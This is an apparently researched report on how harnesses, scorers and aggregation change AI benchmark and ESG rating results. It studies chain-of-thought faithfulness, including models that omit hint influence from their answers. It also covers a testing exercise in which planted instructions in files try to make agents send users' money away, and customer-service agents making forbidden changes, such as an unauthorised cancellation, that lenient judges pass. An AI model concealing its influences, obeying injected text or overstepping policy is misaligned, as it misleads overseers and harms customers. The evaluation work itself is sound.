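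Evaluators make few decisions when running GPQA, because the model just reads a question, reasons and answers with a letter. Epoch finds that the exact wording of the prompt now has little effect on reasoning models' scores on tests like this. The models tested on MMLU in 2023 were much more sensitive to such details.

An *agent*, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, depends on its harness at every step. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Epoch reports that switching the harness changes the result on this benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Small handicaps can add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and one failed step ruins it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time with one harness and 97% with another, the agent completes 74% of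 tasks ($0.99^{30}$) with the first and 40% ($0.97^{30}$) with the second. Real agents can often repair a mistake, so the effect is usually smaller than this.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. An agent must explore and work out the goal for itself (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human testers, who between them could solve every game.

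In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The games and scoring were the same, but the harnesses differed. The *Standard harness* gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses features OpenAI built for long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it grows too long (OpenAI calls this compaction).

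| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning affects the score heavily with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 against $26,000. The gain in the bottom row is odd, because a model with its reasoning switched off should have little reasoning to preserve. Compaction may account for much of that gain, but the table doesn't separate its effect from that of preserved reasoning. ARC Prize tests with single runs as a matter of policy, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be noise.

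#### What the two sides argued

The dispute began with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the official test. The score puzzled OpenAI because the model could finish commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

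OpenAI argued that a benchmark score reflects the settings used to test a model as well as the model itself, and that evaluators should use the same settings as OpenAI's products because its models were trained with them. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its explanation of the low ones is plausible, and ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed an even larger gain from the same two features.

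ARC Prize used a bare harness because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and exclude that of engineers who build a system for one task. The news site The Decoder reports a test that supports this concern. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game, which the engineers had in effect solved themselves, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's case. In a reply in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost.

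By September, ARC Prize had decided to report both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under one minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that interface. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it.

Giving every model the same interface can still put some at a disadvantage. A model that learned to work with its past reasoning in view may lose more from the Standard harness than one that learned to keep notes. Comparing models with people is another reason to use the adapter, since human testers did not forget their thoughts after every move. However, Astra could have written better notes in the Standard harness, and choosing what to remember could well be part of the general ability that ARC Prize wants to test.

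#### Comparisons across harnesses

OpenAI announced Astra with the 99.9% figure and presented it as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. Many news reports then compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistaken comparison.

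Even the 38.3% for Sol is easy to misuse. The Decoder compared it with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI had used the public games and ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 on a separate, semi-private set. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, has since claimed 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own software, though nobody independent has confirmed this. If the claim is right, two models that were 32 points apart with the Standard harness score about the same when each has a harness that suits it.

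By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The table has one column for ARC-AGI-3 and no harness labels. Its GPT-6 figure matches the adapter result, while its GPT-5.6 figure is the old Standard result, so anyone who compares the two figures is making the comparison that TNW warned against.

### When a score belongs to the model

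Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, treat a score as a function of three things:

$$R = R(m, h, j),$$

where $m$ is the model, $h$ the harness and $j$ the scorer. A leaderboard fixes one harness $h_0$ and one scorer $j_0$, and its readers take $R(m, h_0, j_0)$ to be a property of $m$ alone.

They propose a condition for reading it that way. Let $D_{\text{claimed}}$ be the set of decisions that the benchmark is supposed to test, and $D_{\text{model}}$ the set that the harness leaves to the model. Then the condition is

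$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}},$$

together with a scorer that always gives better work a higher mark. If the harness makes some of the claimed decisions itself, the evaluator can either hand them back to the model or describe the score as the performance of model and harness together.

The condition fails in the original version of ComtradeBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The task is to collect trade records from a deliberately unreliable service, retry after errors, remove duplicates and totals, and submit a clean list. In that version, the harness did all of this. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

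The researchers then varied the harness and the scorer separately for seven models. With the original harness, all seven submitted identical files, so no scorer could have told the models apart. When the models had to do the work and a scorer compared their lists with the true records, four models scored 1.00, GPT-4o scored 0.40, and the other two scored 0.

A bare harness can also distort a score by adding demands that the benchmark was not meant to test. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models that scored 0, collected about 83% of the records in a version where the harness turned the pages and wrote the final file. It failed when it had to write out the long list itself, which has little to do with coping with an unreliable service.

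A test can't measure how well a model chooses if the model always makes the same choice. In that intermediate version, the models' only choice was whether to retry or skip after an error, and in 120 runs they never skipped.

For ARC-AGI-3, whether the condition is met depends on which decisions the benchmark claims to test. ARC Prize lists four abilities: exploring, modelling the game, setting goals, and planning and carrying out the plan. Both harnesses leave all four to Astra, and neither contains knowledge of the games. If the benchmark tests only those four, the 99.9% score is good evidence that Astra can learn such games when it keeps its reasoning. If it also tests managing one's own memory through written notes, only the Standard score measures that ability. The hand-made harness for Opus 4.6 fails the condition either way, because people had done the modelling in advance.

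Access to tools can also make test conditions differ. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Human testers didn't have these tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

It is less clear how often the choice of harness changes a ranking. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer, using each of the benchmark's four harnesses. A model's score differed by up to 0.267 between harnesses, and the order of the models changed. But each model attempted only 15 tasks per harness, once each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant. The MMLU and ARC-AGI-3 results are much firmer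 evidence that test conditions can change a comparison.

### Best achievable and typical performance

Evaluators often disagree about conditions because they want to know different things. One wants the best a model can do, and another wants to know what its users will get. For a fixed scorer, these are

$$R_{\text{best}}(m) = \max_h R(m, h, j), \qquad R_{\text{typical}}(m) = \sum_h w_h \, R(m, h, j),$$

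where $w_h$ is the share of real use that takes place with harness $h$.

Ranking models by best score can give the opposite order from ranking them by typical score. Suppose model A scores 80 with an elaborate harness and 40 with a basic one, while model B scores 65 and 60. A has the higher best score. But if three-quarters of use is with the basic harness and the rest is with the elaborate one, A's typical score is 50 and B's is about 61.

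Someone who asks whether a model could carry out a dangerous task needs the model's best score, since a determined attacker will look for a good harness. A firm choosing a model for its staff needs the score under the conditions they will work in. Epoch recommends a standardised harness for comparing models, and leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code for finding out what the most capable systems can do. A standardised harness may not give exactly the best score or the score in everyday use. Astra scored well below its best with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which also isn't how OpenAI's customers use the model.

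Nobody can try every harness, so any measured maximum may be too low. Sol's 13.3% on the public games looked like the model's limit until someone changed two settings. But when an evaluator tries several setups and reports the highest score, chance tends to make that score too high. If four setups are equally good and each result has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will be about 2 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the setup and another to measure the score.

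An average score can also hide how much a model's results vary from run to run. On the bare version of ComtradeBench, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored 0 and Haiku's worst scored 0.787. GPT-4o was erratic too, and Zhang and colleagues found out why on one task by running the model 30 times. It kept asking the service for page 0 instead of page 1. It solved the task in the 14 runs where it eventually tried another number and failed in the 16 where it didn't.

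## When the scorers differ

The scorer can change a result, just as the harness can. Researchers can measure this effect by scoring the same model outputs with different scorers. Any difference in the results then comes from the scoring, because the prompts, the tools and the random variation in the run are the same.

### Three scores for the same reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. Reading it could help people catch a model that is planning something harmful, but only if the text is *faithful*, meaning that it shows what influenced the answer.

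Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined how much a faithfulness score depends on the scorer. He gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions, once plain and once with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Some hints stated that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, that the automatic grader expected it, or that it came from a break-in to the answer key. Others put the answer in tags made to look like part of the dataset. Young counted a model as influenced by the hint if it switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 cases. His faithfulness rate is the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

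Three scorers marked the same 10,276 texts:

- A *pattern matcher* searches for 38 expressions such as "the professor suggested" and marks a text faithful if it finds one.
- A *pipeline* runs the pattern matcher and sends every text without a match to three language models, which decide by majority vote.
- Claude Sonnet 4 reads every text and decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

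The faithfulness rate was 74.4% when scored by the pattern matcher, 82.6% by the pipeline and 69.7% by Sonnet. The pattern matcher's figure is doubtful because its results average about 74% across models but about 82% across hint types, although both averages cover the same texts. For each of the other two scorers, the two averages match.

The gap was widest for the professor hint, where the pipeline marked 97.3% of the texts faithful and Sonnet marked 53.9%. The pipeline marked 883 texts faithful that Sonnet marked unfaithful, and the reverse happened for 2. A typical disputed text mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and also arrives at B. The pattern matcher detects the mention of the professor and marks the text faithful. Sonnet marks it unfaithful because it judges that the professor played no part in the argument.

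Young concludes that the scorers answer different questions. The pattern matcher checks whether the text *mentions* the hint, and Sonnet judges whether the reasoning *relies* on it. Both are reasonable definitions of faithfulness. Under the stricter one, the chemistry text is unfaithful because the model presents B as the result of its own analysis, although it chose another answer when it had no hint. (Even that is an inference, since a model may occasionally change its answer by chance.)

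The choice of scorer also changed the order of the models. These are five of the twelve, with faithfulness rates in per cent:

| Model | Pattern matcher | Pipeline | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models when scored by the pipeline and seventh when scored by Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but with only 12 models the true value could plausibly be from 0.16 to 0.90. Qwen fell largely because of the professor hint, for which Sonnet accepted only 24.2% of Qwen's texts, compared with 96.4% for the hint about the grader.

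An earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported a faithfulness rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1. That figure is not directly comparable with the 74.8% and 94.8% above because it comes from different texts, while those two come from the same ones. In a companion paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), Young lists several reasons for the difference from 39%. His hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and his version of the Sonnet scorer probably accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. Nobody has separated these effects.

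A scorer's result can also depend on which part of the output it reads. In the companion paper, Young ran a simple keyword search separately on the models' reasoning and final answers. The search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A researcher who reads the reasoning could call that model open about its influences, while a user who sees only the answers could say it hides all of them.

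### Cohen's kappa

Two scorers who say "faithful" nearly every time will usually agree, even if neither has read the text. *Cohen's kappa* is a measure of agreement that allows for this. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two scorers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Young's counts for the professor hint are enough to calculate it:

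| | Sonnet: faithful | Sonnet: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: faithful | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| Pipeline: unfaithful | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

The scorers agreed on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 texts, so $p_o$ is 1,149/2,034, or 0.565. The pipeline said "faithful" for 97.2% of the texts and Sonnet for 53.9%. If the verdicts were unrelated, both would say "faithful" for 0.972 × 0.539 = 0.524 of the texts and "unfaithful" for 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.013, which makes $p_e$ 0.537. Therefore

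$$\kappa = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06.$$

The kappa of 0.06 between the pipeline and Sonnet is low almost entirely because Sonnet was stricter. Sonnet accepted roughly half of the texts that the pipeline accepted, and only two that the pipeline rejected. Because the pipeline accepted 881 more texts than Sonnet, the two had to disagree on at least 881, and they disagreed on 885. With totals that far apart, kappa could not have been higher than about 0.064.

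The hint about the grader shows the opposite pattern. The pipeline accepted 80.6% of those texts and Sonnet accepted 77.7%, but they disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 texts. Each scorer accepted hundreds of texts that the other rejected, so most of the disagreements cancelled out and the totals differed by only 83. Kappa was still 0.42, the highest for any hint.

### A judge that agrees with itself

An AI agent that serves customers can do harm that a chain of thought can't, because it can change a company's records. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares several ways of scoring such agents on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench, which simulates customers as τ-bench does. Im recorded 2,160 conversations across 90 tasks, along with every change the agents made to the database.

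τ²-bench has its own scoring program, which compares the final database and the agent's actions with a stored correct answer. A company has no stored answers for its real customers, so it may use an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the conversation and returns pass or fail. Im used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and had it read every conversation twice.

The judge gave the same verdict both times for 98.2% of the conversations, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. When they disagreed, the judge was almost always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and it failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

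To find out which was more accurate, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any scorer's verdict. They asked whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the company's policy, and made the right decision about changing the database. They then weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 conversations. The benchmark's scoring matched the human label on the task 82% of the time, and the judge's did 58% of the time. The benchmark wrongly failed about 11% of all conversations and wrongly passed 7%.

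In 11 of the 120 cases, the agent made a change it should not have made, and the judge passed all 11. In one of them, the agent cancelled a booking even though the airline's policy did not allow it, and the conversation ended politely.

The judge had read shortened versions of long conversations and had not seen the company's policy. Im therefore repeated the test with full conversations, with and without the policy, and with two stronger models:

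| Judge | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |

Giving the weaker judges the full text and the policy made almost no difference to their verdicts, so missing information does not explain their failures. The policy made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, which then caught every forbidden change but also gave failing verdicts to most of the conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

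Im also tried a rule that uses no language model. It fails a conversation if the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or made no change when the task called for one. The rule necessarily caught all 11 forbidden changes, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none. A fairer test is all 53 conversations in which the human labellers thought the agent's decision about the database was wrong. The rule caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's scoring caught 40. In most of the cases the rule missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

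There are only eleven cases, all the judges came from OpenAI, and Im was one of the two labellers. The judge's leniency is still well supported, because it also appears in the comparison with the benchmark across all 2,160 conversations.

### How scorer errors change a score

Two numbers describe the errors of a pass/fail scorer. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it passes, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of real failures that it passes.

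Let $p$ be the true success rate. Real successes make up a share $p$ of the outputs, and the scorer passes a fraction TPR of them. Real failures make up the remaining $1-p$, and it passes a fraction FPR of those. The rate it reports is therefore, on average,

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR} \times p + \text{FPR} \times (1 - p).$$

Suppose model A truly succeeds 40% of the time and model B 35%. The scorer recognises 90% of the successes of both. It passes 5% of A's failures but 20% of B's, perhaps because B's wrong answers sound more convincing. Then

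$$\text{A: } 0.9 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.39, \qquad \text{B: } 0.9 \times 0.35 + 0.20 \times 0.65 = 0.445.$$

The scorer reports 39% for A and 44.5% for B, which puts the worse model ahead by 5.5 points.

The order can't reverse in this way if the scorer has the same error rates for both models. Subtracting one observed rate from the other then gives

$$\text{observed difference} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(p_A - p_B).$$

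If a scorer has the same TPR and FPR on both models, and TPR is greater than FPR, the better model still comes out ahead, but by less. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, A's lead shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. Chouldechova and colleagues, in their work on attack success rates, therefore worry about scorers that make more errors on one model than on another.

Scorer errors also tend to push scores towards the middle. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the judge passes 90% of successes (TPR 0.9) and 30% of failures (FPR 0.3). A model with a true success rate below 75% then looks better than it is, because the judge wrongly passes more failures than it misses successes. Above 75%, the reverse happens and the model looks worse than it is.

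The same formula applies to Im's results. By his weighted estimates, the agents handled the task correctly in about 57% of conversations. The GPT-4.1-mini judge had a TPR of about 0.97 and an FPR of about 0.92, so it marked 95% of conversations as successful. At those rates, an agent that failed every task would score 92%, only 5 points below one that never failed.

### Correcting for the errors

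If the error rates are known, anyone can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example above, it corrects model A's 39% to (0.39 − 0.05)/0.85 = 40%, and model B's 44.5% to (0.445 − 0.20)/0.70 = 35%.

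In practice, nobody knows the error rates in advance. The evaluator has people label a sample of outputs, called a calibration set, and counts how often the judge is right. This adds uncertainty that a larger test can't remove. If the judge has scored an unlimited number of outputs, and the calibration set contains $m_1$ real successes and $m_0$ real failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

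$$\frac{(1-p)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})/m_0 + p^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})/m_1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}.$$

If a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 reports a 70% success rate, the corrected rate is 67%. With 100 successes and 100 failures in the calibration set, the 95% margin is still about 8 points either way.

The correction needs a judge that is clearly better than guessing, because the formula divides by TPR − FPR. For Im's GPT-4.1-mini judge this difference is only about 0.045, so a 1-point error in the observed rate would become an error of about 22 points in the corrected rate. If TPR and FPR are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about success and the formula divides by zero.

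The judge's error rates also have to be the same in the calibration set as in the outputs it scores. Lee and colleagues show that a difference in the share of successes between the two sets does not by itself bias the correction, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. But the correction could be biased if, say, the judge is easily fooled by one model's style. Many evaluators would still like to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model, since human labels are expensive.

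Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With Mistral Large as the judge, TPR − FPR for biology questions was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. For mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could be due to chance. Correcting both models' biology scores with the same error rates made the better model look worse, and the error margin did not include the true difference. In Fiedler's simulations, scores with a shared correction could be further from the truth than uncorrected scores.

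A safer method starts from the human labels for the model under test. The evaluator takes the success rate that people found in a sample of its outputs, then adjusts it by how much the judge's rate on all the outputs differs from the judge's rate on the sample:

$$\hat p = \text{human rate on sample} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on all} - \text{judge's rate on sample}).$$

The evaluator chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and a poor judge gets a $\lambda$ near zero. With a useless judge, the estimate uses only the human labels, while the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes very unstable. Fiedler found that the $\lambda$ estimator performed well across his simulations. But it requires separate human labels for each model, which removes most of the saving that made the shortcut attractive.

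Researchers sometimes have to assume that a scorer's error rates on one kind of item also hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether items from two reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of the 70 pairs that humans had labelled similar and 91 of the 94 they had labelled dissimilar, and the researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. The labelled set had no pairs in which both reviews were by humans, so the researchers had to assume that the same rates applied to those pairs. They acknowledge that they did not test this assumption.

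*Catching One in Five* (2026), on judges that monitor agents handling customers' transactions, points out that the correction breaks down when a judge reports no faults. If the judge flags 0%, the formula returns zero or a negative number. Yet the judge would also flag 0% if it were unable to detect the faults in that particular batch, however common they were. Only independent human checks can show whether the batch had no faults or the judge missed them. Those checks also have to count the same thing as the judge's report, because a judge's success at spotting *types* of fault can't be used to correct its count of faulty *messages*.

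Finally, the correction treats the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling their differences. Im's two labellers agreed fairly well about whether the agent had handled the task (kappa 0.69) but much less about whether it had followed the policy (0.31). No automatic scorer matched their final policy labels more often than a rule that labels everything "compliant", which was right 69% of the time. With labels this uncertain, a judge's error rate on policy is hard to interpret.

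### Judges and people in nine languages

The international network of government institutes that had compared GSM8K scores in 2024 later ran a larger test of LLM judges, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The institutes gave two AI agents tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks the request itself was harmful, while in others it was harmless but a file or website contained a planted instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The institutes ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and two judge models and human annotators marked each result.

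The main measure was the *discrepancy rate*, the share of tasks on which a judge and the human annotators disagreed about pass or fail. Depending on the language, it ranged from 15% to 36% for the larger judge and from 23% to 41% for the smaller one. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, gives averages of about 23% and 28% and concludes that such judges can't yet reliably replace people. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The smaller judge's developer claims support only for English, so its disagreement with annotators in other languages is not surprising.

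The judges were more lenient than the annotators for most languages, but both judges were stricter for Mandarin Chinese. A correction based on English labels could therefore push the Mandarin scores in the wrong direction.

A discrepancy rate doesn't show how wrong a judge's overall score is. It adds the two kinds of error together, while their effects on the score partly cancel:

$$\text{discrepancy rate} = \text{FPR}(1-p) + (1-\text{TPR})\,p,$$

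$$\text{error in the score} = \text{FPR}(1-p) - (1-\text{TPR})\,p.$$

A judge with a discrepancy rate of 23% could report a pass rate that is correct or as much as 23 points off. In Im's study, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy wrongly passed 13.1% of conversations and wrongly failed 13.2%. It misjudged more than a quarter of them, but its overall success rate was almost exactly right because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. That may be good enough for reporting the agent's average performance, but not for deciding which customers need an apology.

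The exercise's figures are only a rough guide to how good the judges are. The institutes ran each task once per agent and language, and translation errors made some of the tools fail. Seah and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of whether the annotators could see the judges' verdicts. They say in one place that the verdicts were available for reference, and in another that the organisers kept them off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing people. If some annotators looked at the verdicts, the real discrepancy rates are probably higher than reported.

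### Error or a different definition?

When two scorers disagree about an output, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may have applied different definitions. Repeating the scoring or looking at the direction of the disagreement can't show which happened. For example, Sonnet would reject half of the pipeline's texts for the professor hint if it used a stricter definition, or if it used the same definition but often overlooked evidence.

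A better test is to write down the question each scorer was meant to answer and have people answer both for a sample of the disputed outputs. Suppose people read 100 of the 883 texts that only the pipeline accepted. If they find that 98 mention the professor but only 5 rely on him, both scorers were nearly always right by their own standards, and the gap comes from their different definitions. If 60 rely on him, Sonnet was wrong about those 60 by its own standard. Shin ran this test with an AI judge instead of people, scoring each flattery detector against separate labels for exposure and manifestation. Young had no human labels, so nobody has yet done it for faithfulness.

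His data do allow a partial check. The three models in the pipeline and Sonnet received the same prompt, which asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Whenever the pipeline rejected a text, the pattern matcher had found no mention of the hint and most of the three models had answered no. Sonnet answered yes for 722 of these texts. The difference between mention and reliance can't explain these cases, which make up about a quarter of the 2,768 disagreements between Sonnet and the pipeline. In one of them, a model wrote that an answer fitted "the expected format", and Sonnet took this as a reference to the dataset tags. Either some scorer misapplied the question or the question was too vague to have one answer. The three models may also have missed something, because they read at most 4,000 characters of the reasoning.

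Young attributes the gap to a difference between constructs, not to measurement error. He is probably right about the professor hint. The pattern matcher alone accepted 96.8% of those texts, so if his figures for each hint are correct, nearly all of the 883 depend on whether a mention is enough. For the dataset tags, where Sonnet alone accepted 297 texts and the pipeline alone accepted 151, scorer error or a vague question is a better explanation.

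Im's study contains a case of each kind. His two labellers at first agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of conversations. They then decided that a conversation complies if its final outcome does, even if the agent made a misstep and corrected it. When they labelled the conversations again, they agreed on 74%, which suggests that they had partly been using different definitions. The weaker judges' approval of forbidden changes looks like error, since they had the policy and the full conversation and still passed 10 or 11 of the 11. GPT-5.6 Sol's severity is harder to classify. It may have counted every misstep as a violation, including those the labellers had agreed to excuse. Adding the labellers' rule to the judge's prompt would be a simple test of this, but Im did not try it.

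Some disputes in the institutes' exercise can be settled without further testing. One judge correctly identified that an agent had begun a harmful task but still labelled the result an outright refusal, which is a mistake under any definition. Judges also classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. But the human annotators disagreed about some cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Until someone decides that question, neither a pass nor a fail can be counted as an error.

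## When results are combined, excluded or modelled differently

Two evaluators can agree on every result and still publish different headline numbers, because they may differ in which results they include, how much weight they give each one, and which average or curve they use to combine them. Some of the best evidence on how much these decisions matter comes from finance, where several companies sell ratings of the same firms.

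### Six ratings of the same companies

An ESG rating grades a company's environmental, social and governance conduct, and investors use it to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A company in the top tenth on one ESG rating could be below average on another. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99, but credit agencies have a much clearer target, the chance that a borrower defaults.

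The raters use 709 indicators in total, from 38 at Moody's to 282 at Refinitiv, and no two raters' indicators match exactly. Berg and colleagues therefore sorted them into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and labour practices. They created a category whenever at least two raters had an indicator for the same attribute. They averaged each rater's indicators within a category, then used regression to estimate how much weight the rater gave that category. The resulting formulas accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the published ratings.

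Two ratings of one company can then differ for three reasons:

- *Scope*: one rater includes an attribute, such as lobbying, that the other ignores.
- *Measurement*: both raters include an attribute but score it differently. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of court cases.
- *Weight*: both raters include an attribute, but it counts for more in one rating.

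Let $C_{Aj}$ be rater A's score for the company in category $j$, and $w_{Aj}$ the weight A gives to that category. Rater B has its own scores and weights. Let $w^*_j$ be a shared weight, which Berg and colleagues estimate by fitting one formula to both raters' data. The difference between the two ratings is the sum of three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{scope}} = \sum_{\text{only A}} w_{Aj}\,C_{Aj} - \sum_{\text{only B}} w_{Bj}\,C_{Bj}$$

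$$\Delta_{\text{measurement}} = \sum_{\text{both}} w^*_j\,(C_{Aj} - C_{Bj})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{weight}} = \sum_{\text{both}} \left[(w_{Aj} - w^*_j)\,C_{Aj} - (w_{Bj} - w^*_j)\,C_{Bj}\right]$$

Suppose two raters assess a mining company on three attributes. An average company scores 0 on each, and rater A ignores lobbying.

| Attribute | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
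| Emissions | +1.0 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labour practices | +0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Lobbying | – | – | −1.5 | 0.2 |

A's rating is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, which is well above average. B's is 0.06 − 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.34, so the ratings are 1.18 apart. Averaging the two raters' weights gives a shared weight of 0.45 for both emissions and labour practices. A regression would give slightly different shared weights. Measurement accounts for 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the gap, scope for 0.30 and weight for the remaining 0.16. Weight is the smallest of the three parts even though A gives emissions twice the weight that B does.

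For many companies at once, Berg and colleagues use the variance of the difference, $\Delta$, as their measure of disagreement. The share due to each source is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\Delta_{\text{source}},\, \Delta)}{\text{Var}(\Delta)}.$$

The three shares add up to 100%, but one of them can be negative if it tends to offset another. On average across the 15 pairs of raters, measurement contributed 56%, scope 38% and weight 6%. The average hides large differences between pairs:

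| Pair of raters | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Moody's and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |

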